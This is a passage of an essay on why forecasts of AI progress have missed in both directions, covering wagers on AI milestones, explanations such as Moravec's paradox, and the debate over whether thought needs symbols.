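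OpenAI's GPT-3.5 could answer the question correctly before the end of that year. LeCun's prediction was wrong in direction, and because he had said "never", it can't be defended as a mistake about timing. He may have been right that few people ever write the fact down. But stories about waiters carrying trays, or cups sliding off a bumped desk, imply it, and a network trained on billions of sentences can apparently infer it from them.

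In 2023 LeCun posed a harder puzzle about seven gears in a closed ring, each touching the next. Someone turns one clockwise, and the model must say what another does. Neighbouring gears must turn in opposite directions, which is impossible in a ring with an odd number of gears, so none of them can move. GPT-4 got this right after a user told it that the question came from LeCun, who doubted its abilities. One success with a helpful prompt is weak evidence of reliability, but it shows that the model had learned enough from its training to solve the puzzle.

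LeCun's general position is harder to test. In August 2022 he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. The leading models now learn from images as well as text, so even if one of them did approximate human intelligence, that would not disprove the claim.

### The 2022 wager on seven milestones

In April 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, both AI researchers, objected to a blog post that gave more than a 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. They listed seven milestones and offered to bet at even odds that no more than one would happen by 1 January 2026. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* records that one person took this bet for $500. Another took a version running to 2030, in which Barnett and Besiroglu staked $500 against $1,500.

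Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023, although neither had lost yet. The table shows where the bets stood when the shorter one would have ended.

| Milestone | Reached by 1 January 2026? |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every one of MMLU's 57 subjects | Doubtful |
| A training run of 10³⁰ operations, or one needing $1 billion of computing at cloud prices | Operations no, cost unclear |
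| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | Yes |
| Over 80% on the hardest APPS programming problems at the first attempt | No clear result |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Yes |
| A robot that washes and puts away dishes reliably at nearly human speed | No |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | No qualifying figures from Tesla |

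OpenAI's o1 passed 90% on a sample of MATH problems in September 2024, and the gold-medal scores came in July 2025. Two milestones were enough to win the bet, so conceding was the right decision. The other five show how much can depend on a bet's exact terms. The best models averaged well above 80% on MMLU by 2025, but Aryo Gema and colleagues had found in 2024 that 57% of the virology questions they checked contained errors, so a model that knows virology well may be unable to score 80% on that subject.

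Barnett's explanation was that the pair had not looked closely at the tests. The 6.9% record on MATH had made the benchmark seem very hard, but it came from a version of GPT-2, an old, small model. When Barnett finally downloaded the problems, about 80% of them looked like simple exercises in applying a formula. He stood by only his prediction about the dishwashing robot.

Barnett's loss did not prove the blog post right, because someone can expect all seven milestones and still think dangerous AI is decades away. Barnett argued this even before he conceded, since he saw a large gap between doing well on benchmarks and transforming the economy. A win would not have proved the post wrong either, because someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance can still think that two of these milestones are unlikely by 2026.

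### Two bets on mathematics

The gold medal also settled a disagreement between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers. In early 2022, Christiano put the chance of AI winning gold by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a hit for Yudkowsky. His estimate was closer, but giving a chance above 16% is not the same as predicting a win. Christiano also gave only a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the contests through 2025. No model solved the hardest problem in 2025, though several did a year later.

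Besiroglu, who had lost the 2022 wager by expecting too little of AI, made a more optimistic bet in March 2025. He bet Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, that by 2030 AI would be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal. The AI had to work on its own and use no more than $100,000 of computing per paper, and Litt would judge the result. Litt staked $750 against Besiroglu's $250, which made sense only if he thought AI had less than a 25% chance of succeeding.

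Litt argued that models already knew far more mathematics than any person, and that a human with that knowledge would be doing excellent work. Since the models weren't doing such work, he reasoned that they lacked other abilities, which he expected to take a long time to develop. But he thought AI would probably contribute to an *Annals* paper by 2030.

Litt conceded in August 2026, less than 18 months later, shortly after OpenAI announced that its Astra model had produced new results on ten open questions. In an interview for Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, he said that the event he had bet against had not happened yet but that he expected it very soon. He said that some of the abilities the models had lacked were easier to acquire than he had thought, and that others were unnecessary because the models' strengths made up for them. He had also assumed that a model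 able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but the models' excellent work was limited to what he called a small sliver of mathematics.

So Litt was wrong about the date and partly right about the gap between people and machines. The November results came closer to the terms but did not clearly meet them. The Riemann hypothesis is a number theory problem of the highest importance, but Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude, and the first release was 17 million lines of Lean code with no conventional paper. Later that month Anthropic released a paper written by Claude, but it was about the complexity of algebraic calculations, not number theory.

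### The bets still open

When Musk said in May 2022 that AI with the flexibility of human intelligence would probably exist by 2029, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. Other people raised the pool to $500,000, but Musk did not take the bet. For Musk to win, AI would have had to pass at least three of five tests that Marcus had drawn up with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. The tests were to follow a film, answer questions about a novel that go beyond the literal text, cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check.

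In December 2024 Marcus made a bet on a harder list of tasks with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity; otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. Brundage would need to be about 91% confident for these odds to be worth taking. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage warn that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence rather than Marcus's. An early forecast by 54 people in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning.

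The list keeps four of the five earlier tests and drops cooking because the two men wanted to exclude robots. Judges will decide the outcome but have not ruled on any task yet, so the statuses below are estimates.

| Task | December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | Arguable | Models can process video, but evidence on whole films is thin |
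| Answer searching questions about a new novel | Probably met | Models can take in an entire novel and discuss its characters' motives |
| Write obituaries of New York Times quality without obvious inventions | Arguable | Searching for sources helps with facts, less with style |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Unmet | Progress is slow and uneven between games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Arguable | Software can check citations, but lawyers have repeatedly filed invented ones |
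| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Arguable | Length is no longer the obstacle, but reliability is |
| Write a Pulitzer-calibre book almost unaided | Unmet | No known example |
| Write an Oscar-calibre screenplay almost unaided | Unmet | No known example |
| Make a Nobel-calibre discovery almost unaided | Arguable | The mathematics is important enough, but people still guided much of it |
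| Turn published proofs into checkable form | Probably met | AI now writes very large proofs in Lean |

Marcus predicted in 2025 that no single system would manage more than four of the ten tasks by the end of that year. Taylor judges that he was right, and that AI could perhaps pass only the reading test by then. The situation has changed most for the proof task. After a mathematician questioned the original wording, Marcus and Brundage narrowed the task to 20 papers from different areas that rely on results already in computer libraries. The system must succeed on all 20, which is strict but much easier than the first version, which called for "arbitrary" proofs.

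The code task is hard to judge. Models can write programs far longer than 10,000 lines, but few human teams could promise that a program of that length has no bugs. A model with a 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks still fails half the time on tasks of that length. A strict judge could therefore reject every system, while a lenient one might check only whether users run into trouble.

Planned Obsolescence reports that Claude Opus 4.7 needed about 112,000 steps over several months to finish the video game Pokémon Red. A newer model, Fable, finished the similar Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours in June. That may be close to a ten-year-old's pace, but Pokémon is an old game with many web pages about it, and the bet requires a model to learn the basics of almost any new game and solve original puzzles in it.

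Some of the terms help Brundage. A task counts if AI could do it with about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried. The judges may also allow some tailoring to individual tasks, as long as the ten tasks don't require ten completely separate systems.

By these estimates, Musk's side of the 2022 offer needs one more success by 2029, most likely in film or code. Passing three tests would not prove a claim of general intelligence, since that was only Marcus's minimum for taking such a claim seriously. Brundage would have seven tasks even if the judges accepted all five arguable ones along with the two that AI can probably do. He would still need AI to write a prize-worthy book or screenplay, or to learn to play almost any new video game in an afternoon, by the end of 2027.

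## Why do these forecasts miss in both directions?

Hinton, Litt and Barnett all knew a good deal about their subjects, so ignorance doesn't explain their misses well. Critics, historians and forecasters have proposed many other explanations, but most account only for expecting too much of machines or only for expecting too little, and many were proposed after the event. An explanation deserves more trust if it also fits cases that came after it was proposed.

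### Why people expected too much

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus found that researchers in several branches of AI had an early success with the easy part of a task, predicted rapid progress, and then got stuck. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos beat a weak chess player on a small board, and the next year Simon forecast a computer champion within ten years. The chess program that Simon then wrote with Newell and J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. In the decade after the first mechanical dictionary, five US government agencies spent about $16 million on automatic translation, and the main result was a better understanding of how complicated language is.

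Dreyfus later called this mistake the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to believe that any improvement in a program, however small, is progress along a continuous path to intelligence. Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that, by this reasoning, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards a flight to the moon.

The fallacy fits the perceptron of 1958 well. Rosenblatt's program could tell whether a square was on the left or the right, and he expected its successors to recognise people and call out their names. The fallacy fits later networks less well. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) gives the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, and GPT-3 as examples of systems that people described as steps towards general intelligence. Today's leading models owe little to Deep Blue, but GPT-3 was an early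 version of them, and language models gained many of their abilities by getting larger.

So the fallacy is a sound warning that a first step may lead nowhere, but it doesn't show which first steps will. Evidence of continued improvement is more useful. Dreyfus pointed out in 1965 that chess programs had hardly improved in nine years, whereas Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that language models were improving steadily with size.

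Moravec's paradox is a more specific explanation. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers can easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but it is very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He attributed this to evolution, which has refined the senses and movement for a billion years, while deliberate reasoning is recent. People see and walk so well that they don't notice how difficult it is. This would lead them to expect too much of machines at physical and perceptual tasks and too little at abstract ones. In 1959, even Bar-Hillel, who collected other people's failed forecasts, repeated an estimate that a versatile print-reading machine was about five years away. According to Dreyfus, none was in sight in 1963.

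The 2016 survey of AI researchers is a fair test of Moravec's paradox because it came long after he described it. The respondents' forecasts were too early for robots folding laundry and far too late for AI winning the Putnam competition, and both errors are in the direction the paradox implies.

Networks were classifying photographs well by 2012 and holding conversations by 2022, years before they could do research mathematics. In 2021 Mitchell still counted conversation among the hardest challenges for machines and complex mathematics among the easier ones. Moravec's paradox began as an observation about hand-written programs, and nobody could write down how to recognise a face. Networks learn to do this from examples. The paradox now holds best for physical tasks, perhaps because the internet has billions of photographs but very few records of what hands feel when they fold a shirt.

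Mitchell lists four fallacies behind excessive optimism, including the first-step fallacy, the assumption that what is easy for people is easy for machines, and the use of "wishful mnemonics", a phrase from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. In 1976 McDermott complained that a programmer who names part of a program UNDERSTAND may mislead many people, including himself. He suggested calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed it understood anything. Mitchell extends the complaint to benchmarks. By 2021 networks had outscored people on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, but the test covers only a small part of general language understanding, and networks can pass some tests of this kind by exploiting accidental patterns in the questions.

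Misleading names should make people expect too much, as in the headlines Mitchell collects about computers reading better than humans. But Barnett expected too little on MATH, because he judged its problems by a low score before reading them. Forecasters who don't examine what a test contains can err in either direction.

The remaining fallacy is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell argues that human thought depends on the body, emotions and social life, and that researchers who ignore this will expect too much of networks that have none of these. Mitchell's examples include Hinton's guess that understanding documents at a human level would take trillions of connections. The largest networks then had billions, and Hinton was sure that "the hardware people will fix that".

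Evidence since 2021 has weakened this explanation, at least for language and mathematics. Networks without bodies can answer LeCun's question about the table and prove theorems, and Hinton's guess that they mainly needed to be much larger looks more plausible than the objection to it. Mitchell's evidence from psychology suggests that people may depend on their bodies to think, but it doesn't follow that a machine needs a body to do so.

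A simpler explanation fits Hinton's forecast about radiologists better than any of the four does, which is that a test covers only part of a job. He was thinking about image reading, not the rest of a radiologist's work. The same problem helps explain the forecasts about self-driving cars. In 2016 Business Insider expected 10 million of them on the road by 2020. A car that can handle an ordinary trip may still fail in the rare situations that make driving dangerous.

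This gap should make forecasts about jobs too high even when forecasts about test scores are too low. It is less reliable for predicting how revenue forecasts will miss. AI companies' revenue grew faster than Cotra and the LEAP panel expected, probably because customers will pay for help with part of a job.

### Why people expected too little

In the 1963 article where he discussed neural networks, Shannon also gave a general reason why forecasts can be too cautious. People tend to extend the past in a straight line, he wrote, while science and technology tend to grow exponentially. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every four months, it reaches 8 after one year and 64 after two. Someone who sees it rise by 7 in the first year and expects the same rise in the second will forecast 15, less than a quarter of the correct figure.

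The LEAP panel expected METR's time horizon to double by December, but the doubling came in April. The panellists may have made this kind of error, or they may have assumed exponential growth and chosen too low a rate. Cotra did extend a straight line, for the Epoch Capabilities Index, and came within five points of the November figure.

Forecasters are sometimes better off extending a trend in a straight line. Under Kaplan's scaling law, even exponential growth in a network's size brings only steady improvement. Test scores can't grow exponentially for long either, because they can't exceed 100%. Whether a curve should be expected to bend upwards therefore depends on what it measures. Some of the worst misses probably didn't involve a curve. The researchers who expected a Millennium-type result around 2054 had no series of partly solved Millennium problems to extend.

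Forecasters also underestimate neural networks when they treat the limits of one design as limits of every design. Minsky and Papert did this in *Perceptrons* (1969) when they guessed that more layers would be "sterile". Block objected in his 1970 review, so the problem could be seen at the time. Papert had criticized the same mistake a year before *Perceptrons* came out. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), he accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none could exist.

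Researchers' trust in theorems may have made these forecasts worse. Single-layer networks had a convergence proof, and multilayer networks had none. Researchers still valued mathematical elegance highly in the 2000s, and by 2008 many had moved to support vector machines, which had a much tidier theory. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes a Princeton lecture that year that made neural networks seem like a backwater.

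Experiments would not have corrected the theorists in the 1960s. Widrow's group repeatedly tried and failed to train two layers, and even the demonstrations of the 1980s were too small to settle anything. The theorems were true, but the theorists wrongly assumed that practical problems would resemble the worst cases, and only large experiments could show that they didn't.

Those experiments came late, and Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise* tries to explain why. It argues that researchers with slow computers and little data can always get better results by building their own knowledge into a program. A general method that has to learn everything looks worst in these conditions, even if it would do better with more computing power. It therefore gets little funding, and without funding nobody can run the experiments that would show its strength. Its supporters can only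 say it will work on future computers, which sounds like wishful thinking. The essay calls this an "epistemic trap", which lasts until computing is so cheap that a researcher can do the work with almost no funding.

In 1987 the hand-written rules of DECtalk pronounced English better than NETtalk did, and symbolic programs still beat neural networks at NetHack in 2021. The image network that won in 2012 ran on two graphics cards that cost about $500 each. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay by gwern, credits Moravec with foreseeing the importance of affordable hardware. In 1998 he wrote that AI research would have to wait for affordable machines because physicists would get the supercomputers. He expected computers costing about $1,000 to match animals between a lizard and a mouse in the 2010s and to rival people in the 2020s.

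The account's claim that better ideas would have made little difference is too strong. If Papert was right that the demonstrations of the 1980s could have run on the computers of 1970, the field missed about fifteen years of small successes because it had no way to train several layers. No one knows whether those successes would have attracted enough money to speed up the large ones.

The trap also can't explain the more recent underestimates. By 2021, when Steinhardt's forecasters expected so little progress on MATH, anyone could see what large networks had already done. The trap is an even worse explanation for the survey of December 2024. It is more plausible that these forecasters paid too little attention to the tests and to the rate of progress.

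Gwern did not see the boom coming either. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, gwern admits to having been sceptical about scaling for years and to having expected the gains to start fading at around 100 billion weights. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and the gains had not started to fade. The essay names a few people who had expected large networks to succeed, but nobody who had made a numerical prediction of GPT-3's abilities. The earlier essay asks which graph people should have believed in the 1990s, and gwern could not remember one.

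### Money, moving definitions and famous quotations

Competition for funds and standing can push forecasts in both directions. People who need money have a reason to promise too much, and their rivals have a reason to understate what the work can achieve. Muehlhauser reports that Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, told Fortune in 1982 that researchers had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" when funding was scarce. Musk made his promise of a million robotaxis to investors. Minsky and Papert were harsher about multilayer networks in their 1971 report for funding agencies than in their book, which fits Olazaran's account of a struggle over resources.

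Guest and Martin (2025), in *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, point out that private companies now fund much of the science of neural networks while keeping many models' code and training data secret. They see conflicts of interest in this, and they think both critics and advocates take defensive positions too far.

Motives explain the tone of a forecast better than its error. Steinhardt paid his forecasters to be accurate, and their forecasts for MATH were much too low. LeCun said that text would never teach networks that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed, while he was chief AI scientist at a company investing heavily in networks. Almost everyone who makes a public forecast has some interest in the subject, so a critic can find a motive for almost any miss.

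The meaning of success can also shift in either direction after a forecast is made, which hides errors more than it causes them. Dreyfus traced one example through the literature on chess. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon described their program as "good in the opening", although they had not finished debugging it. A year later the mathematician Norbert Wiener told a conference that machines could answer a master's moves correctly into the middle game, and the philosopher Michael Scriven said there that they could already play a good game. The program lost most or all of its few recorded games.

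Sceptics can also change the terms of a forecast after making it. *2019 News*, gwern's review of that year, accuses critics of doing this while networks kept improving at sizes where those critics had expected them to fail. It names none of them, so the charge is hard to check. Hinton provided a clearer example when he later narrowed his radiology forecast to image analysis. Marcus and Brundage avoided the problem by writing down their ten tasks and agreeing on changes before anyone had won.

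Famous quotations distort the record further when they leave out a forecaster's qualifications. In 1960, Simon stated that machines would be able, within twenty years, to do "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser checked the source and found that Simon expected people to keep their advantage in jobs with rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in services that depend on meeting face to face. Simon's date was still far too early, but he had noticed the difficulty of automating physical work 28 years before Moravec published his paradox.

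### What Shannon and Dreyfus did differently

Shannon correctly forecast that neural networks would achieve nothing spectacular for a decade or two. He estimated that the brain had ten billion neurons (the real figure is about 86 billion), while the largest simulated networks had a few thousand. Even with ten billion parts, he said, nobody would know how to connect them. He considered networks separately from programs based on logic or rules of thumb, and he expected the rule-of-thumb programs to do well much sooner. He thought that only a breakthrough in knowledge of the brain could speed networks up. The 1986 revival relied instead on a method from calculus, so his reasoning was only partly right.

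Shannon's other forecasts were worse. In 1955 he and three others proposed the Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in a single summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form abstractions. In 1961 he said he confidently expected something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years, which Mitchell quotes as an example of the period's overconfidence. He did best when he considered one method at a time and compared its size with what the task seemed to need.

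John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Laboratories, was more consistently cautious, although he said he was no expert on computers. At a panel in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704 would eventually read handwriting faster than a person. He set no deadline, so the forecast could not be proved wrong, and Pierce objected, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

Dreyfus checked claims against the record. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had praised a program for finding a geometry proof that he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that Pappus of Alexandria had published it in about AD 300. He also asked which part of a task a program was doing. A strong chess player first notices an interesting area of the board, then works through the possible moves there. The programs could do only the second part, and Dreyfus expected them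 to struggle with any task that required the first. That led him to sort intelligent activities into four groups and say what digital computers could do in each.

| Activity | Examples from 1965 | Dreyfus's forecast | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word translation, memory games | Within reach | Correct |
| Simple formal tasks | Checkers, noughts and crosses, basic logic | Within reach | Correct |
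| Complex formal tasks | Chess, Go, advanced proofs | Possible only to a small extent | Wrong: computers beat the champions at both games and prove major theorems |
| Everyday informal tasks | Translation in context, riddles, distorted patterns | Out of reach | Wrong: neural networks on digital computers do all three |

Muehlhauser judges that Dreyfus was largely correct about the AI of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. That is fair for the programs Dreyfus reviewed, which did stall. The table shows how his claims fared when he generalized from those programs to all digital computers. Muehlhauser suggests that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed by the symbolic methods of the time. This reading is generous, because Dreyfus stated that machines for everyday informal tasks "could not be digital computers". He accepted that a digital computer could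 in principle simulate the brain's chemistry, but dismissed the idea because the calculation would take far too long. He did not foresee that a much cruder network might be enough.

The optimists of the same period are easy to judge too harshly. *AI prediction case study 1*, by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, tries to judge the Dartmouth proposal by what its proposers could have known. They had often solved hard problems by starting with simple models, and computers were already doing calculations that only skilled people could do before. Nothing yet showed that understanding an English sentence would be much harder. The case study concludes that the plan was reasonable but too confident. Muehlhauser tried a similar exercise and guessed that 15 hours of study in the 1960s might have led to agreement with the optimists, and 40 hours to agreement with Shannon and Pierce. He concedes that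 nobody can now read Dreyfus without knowing what happened next.

Mitchell's list and gwern's essay both explained failures and surprises that had already occurred, and both have had mixed success with later cases. Shannon and Dreyfus gave their warnings before most of the outcomes they help explain, but their advice conflicts. Shannon warned in 1963 that forecasts are usually too cautious, and Dreyfus warned in 1965 that early success leads people to expect too much. A forecaster choosing between them for chess in 1965 would have seen nine years of almost no progress in the programs and sided with Dreyfus. But Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, mainly by searching through possible moves very fast, the method Dreyfus had thought was close to its limit.

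## Why was thought said to need symbols?

Dreyfus argued in the 1960s that digital computers could not match human thought because they only follow rules for handling symbols. The best-known argument against neural networks is nearly the opposite. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thinking does consist of handling structured symbols, and that a network without them cannot be a good model of the mind. They were attacking connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with neural networks, and did not forecast what engineers could build. Their argument implies a limit on what engineers could build only if a machine needs the same design as a mind to do the same things. Later critics of neural networks often assumed this.

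### John loves the girl

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument starts from what they call the systematicity of language, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. Any native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. A tourist with a phrase book might manage only one of these, because each phrase has to be learned separately. Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that thought is systematic too, since understanding a sentence normally involves having the thought it expresses.

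Linguists had already made a different argument for symbols, that people can in principle understand endlessly many sentences. Connectionists could deny this, and David Rumelhart and the psychologist James McClelland pointed out that hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed this difficulty to limited memory, but they could set the question aside by arguing from systematicity, which concerns short sentences that people plainly do understand.

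Their argument has five steps:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. A symbol system explains it. Both thoughts have the same parts, and the same rules put them together, so whoever can build one can build the other.
4. A network does not explain it. A unit or pattern of units stands for the whole thought, and a network that has one for the first thought need not have one for the second.
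5. So the mind is not a network at the level of thought.

To show what they mean by parts, Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two simple machines that infer A from "A and B". The symbolic machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever one of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The expression "A and B" contains "A" as a part, so one rule covers every such expression, however long P and Q are. The network connects a unit labelled "A and B" to a unit labelled "A", but it would run the same way without the labels. It needs another connection for "C and D", which its builder could just as easily leave out. Such a network might therefore have gaps that people don't have. It might infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went" but not from "John, Mary and Susan went", or draw the inference only from premises it acquired on Tuesdays.

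A connectionist could try splitting the thought that John loves Mary into features, with one unit for John as the agent (the one who loves) and another for Mary as the patient (the one who is loved). But "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" would then switch on the same units as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". A separate unit for every combination of agent, verb and patient would solve this, but 1,000 people and 100 verbs would require 100 million units, while a language needs only 1,100 words. The network lacks variable binding, a way to attach a particular person to a particular role.

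Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed that a network could have structured symbols. The VAX, a popular computer of the time, was a network of simple elements that switch at a threshold, and it ran symbolic programs. They argued that if a network's representations have no structure, the network doesn't explain systematicity. If the representations do have structure, and the network's operations respond to it, then the network is only one way of building a symbol system. It may interest a biologist, but it offers no new theory of thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to using networks this way, though they expected connectionism to lose many of its fans as a result.

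The dilemma makes their position hard to refute, because a defender can count any network that reasons systematically as an implementation of symbols. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had already put structured representations into networks, so structure could not be the main disagreement. They thought the real issue was whether the cognitive level is autonomous, meaning that psychologists can describe thinking without referring to the network underneath. This is easier to test, because the symbolic description is enough if people follow rules exactly, apart from lapses of memory and attention, but is only a rough summary if their behaviour also depends on how closely a new case resembles old ones.

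### A network that learned the past tense

English verbs became the main test case. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland set out to explain a pattern in how children learn them. At first children correctly use a few past tenses, such as "came" and "went". Later they say "comed" and "goed", and add -ed to invented verbs such as "rick". Eventually they get the irregular verbs right again. Many linguists took the middle stage as evidence that the child had learned a rule. Rumelhart and McClelland thought the rule might exist only in the linguist's description. They pointed out that a honeycomb gets its regular shape from balls of wax pressing on each other, and that no part of it contains a rule for making that shape.

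Their network, one of the most famous of the 1980s revival, was essentially a perceptron. It had 460 input units for the sound of a verb's basic form and 460 output units for the sound of its past tense. Each unit stood for a combination of features in three neighbouring sounds, such as a vowel between two consonants that close off the mouth. Every input was connected directly to every output, with 211,600 trainable weights and no hidden layer. Unlike a perceptron's, the output units switched on with a probability that depended on the weighted sum of their inputs, but training followed Rosenblatt's rule.

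Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. After ten passes, they added 410 more verbs, which raised the share of regular verbs from 20% to 80%, and continued for another 190 passes. For about 20 passes after the change, the network favoured forms like "gived" over "gave" for verbs it had already learned, then gradually recovered. This resembled the three stages in children, although the network contained no explicit rule and no list of exceptions.

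Rumelhart and McClelland then tried 86 verbs that were not in the training set, 72 of them regular. For 60 of the regular verbs, the correct form was among the network's strong answers, and for 48 it was the only one. For six others, including "jump" and "warm", no answer was strong enough to count. A rule that adds -ed would have got all 72 right. Some of the answers were very strange:

| Verb | The network's strong answers |
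|---|---|
| mail | mailed, membled |
| tour | toured, toureder |
| squat | squatted, squat, squawked |
| mate | mated, maded |
| type | typted |
| slip | slept |

Rumelhart and McClelland doubted that people would ever say "membled" or "toureder", as their network had, and suggested that extra connections among the output units could correct such answers. The network probably made these errors because it could not copy a verb's basic form. A rule for regular verbs copies that form, whatever it is, and adds an ending. The network instead had to rebuild every sound of "mail" from separately learned weights, and it sometimes produced the wrong ones.

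### Eight objections to the network

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince admired the network for making exact predictions. But in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), they listed eight faults in the network and concluded that the facts about language are good evidence for rules.

Some of the faults come from the network's code for words. The code represents a word as a set of overlapping triples of sounds and doesn't record how often each triple occurs. In Oykangand, an Australian language, *algal* means "straight" and *algalgal* means "ramrod straight". If # marks the edge of a word, *algal* consists of #al, alg, lga, gal and al#. The longer word contains the same five triples, three of them twice, so the network cannot distinguish the two words.

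The same code also makes some very unnatural languages easy to learn. If every past tense were the verb said backwards, so that "pit" became "tip", the network would only have to link each triple to its mirror image, which is no harder than linking it to itself. No known language works this way, so a good theory of how children learn should not make reversal as easy as copying. Also, because the network receives only sounds, it cannot give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses, although people say that a bell rang and that they wrung out a cloth.

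Pinker and Prince also rejected the network as an explanation of the three stages. The network began to favour "gived" because the experimenters had suddenly added many regular verbs to its training, and records of children's speech showed no such sudden increase when the errors begin. Rumelhart and McClelland had already conceded that their training schedule exaggerated the change, but they thought children's vocabularies grow fast enough to make it a fair approximation.

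These criticisms were largely right about the 1986 network, but most depend on its particular design. A network can also have hidden layers, receive sounds in order and take a word's meaning as input. In *Pinker & Prince Reply (long version)*, an online answer to a critic, Pinker and Prince (1988) denied ever claiming that networks of this type could not learn the past-tense rule in principle. Thirty years later, Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a modern network that got nearly all unseen regular verbs right. Maria Corkery and colleagues then found that such a network's answers to invented verbs varied from one training run to the next, and matched people's answers less well than an older rule-based model's did. So networks can learn the regular past tense, but it is still unclear whether children learn it in the same way.

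### Why the network answers 1110

Marcus, a former student of Pinker's, looked for a limit that would apply to many networks. His *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998) starts from people's ability to extend a rule to things they have never met. Anyone who learns "if glork then frum", and then "glork", can conclude "frum" without knowing what either word means. "Eliminative" connectionism, a term from Pinker and Prince, is the attempt to explain such abilities with networks and no symbols.

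Marcus's simplest example is a network with four input units and four output units that is trained to copy binary numbers. Its eight training examples are the even numbers from 0000 to 1110, which all end in 0. When the network is then given 1111, most people expect it to output 1111, but it outputs 1110.

The weights leading to the last output unit explain this result. Backpropagation changes each of these weights in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from. The last input was 0 in every example, so the weight from the last input to the last output never changes. Say it starts at 0.1. The correct value of the last output was also 0 in every example, so training lowers this unit's bias, perhaps to −4, and pushes its other three weights below zero. For 1111, the weighted sum is then less than −3.9 and the output is below 0.02. The first three output units have learned to copy their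 inputs, but each unit has its own weights, so this does not affect the last one. Adding a hidden layer would not help, because training would still only push the last output toward 0.

The answer 1110 is consistent with the eight examples, which all also fit the rule "copy the first three digits, then write 0". The comparison with people is also a little unfair, because an adult has had years of practice at copying and the network has seen only eight numbers. But babies seem to do something similar with very little practice. In 1999 Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds sequences of syllables such as "ga ti ga". The babies then listened longer to new sequences that broke the pattern, such as "wo fe fe", than to ones that kept it, such as "wo fe wo". Connectionists disputed whether this requires variables.

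The example does show a real difference between a person and the network. A person uses one relation, "the output is x", whatever x happens to be, whereas the network learns a separate relation for each digit and cannot learn from its training how to treat a 1 in the last place. The same problem arises with words. If a network has one unit per word and learns "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", it cannot complete "a blicket is a …", because the output unit for "blicket" was never switched on during training.

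Some networks do give the answer 1111. One design has a single input unit, whose activity represents the whole number, and a single output unit that passes on its weighted input. Training on even numbers sets the weight between them to 1, so the network copies odd numbers too. Another design uses the same weight for all four digits, so what the network learns from the first three also applies to the last. LeCun's digit reader similarly used the same weights across the whole picture, and language models use the same weights at every position in a text.

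Marcus suggested that an architecture that implements symbol manipulation might avoid the problem. A defender of symbols can say that a shared weight implements it, because the weight applies the same operation to any value it receives. A connectionist can answer that the design is still a network whose weight is learned by backpropagation. They would be disagreeing only about what to call the design, since both accept that the network has to reuse in one place what it learns in another. Marcus's example is strong evidence against networks that cannot do this, but not against networks in general.

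### Binding by multiplication

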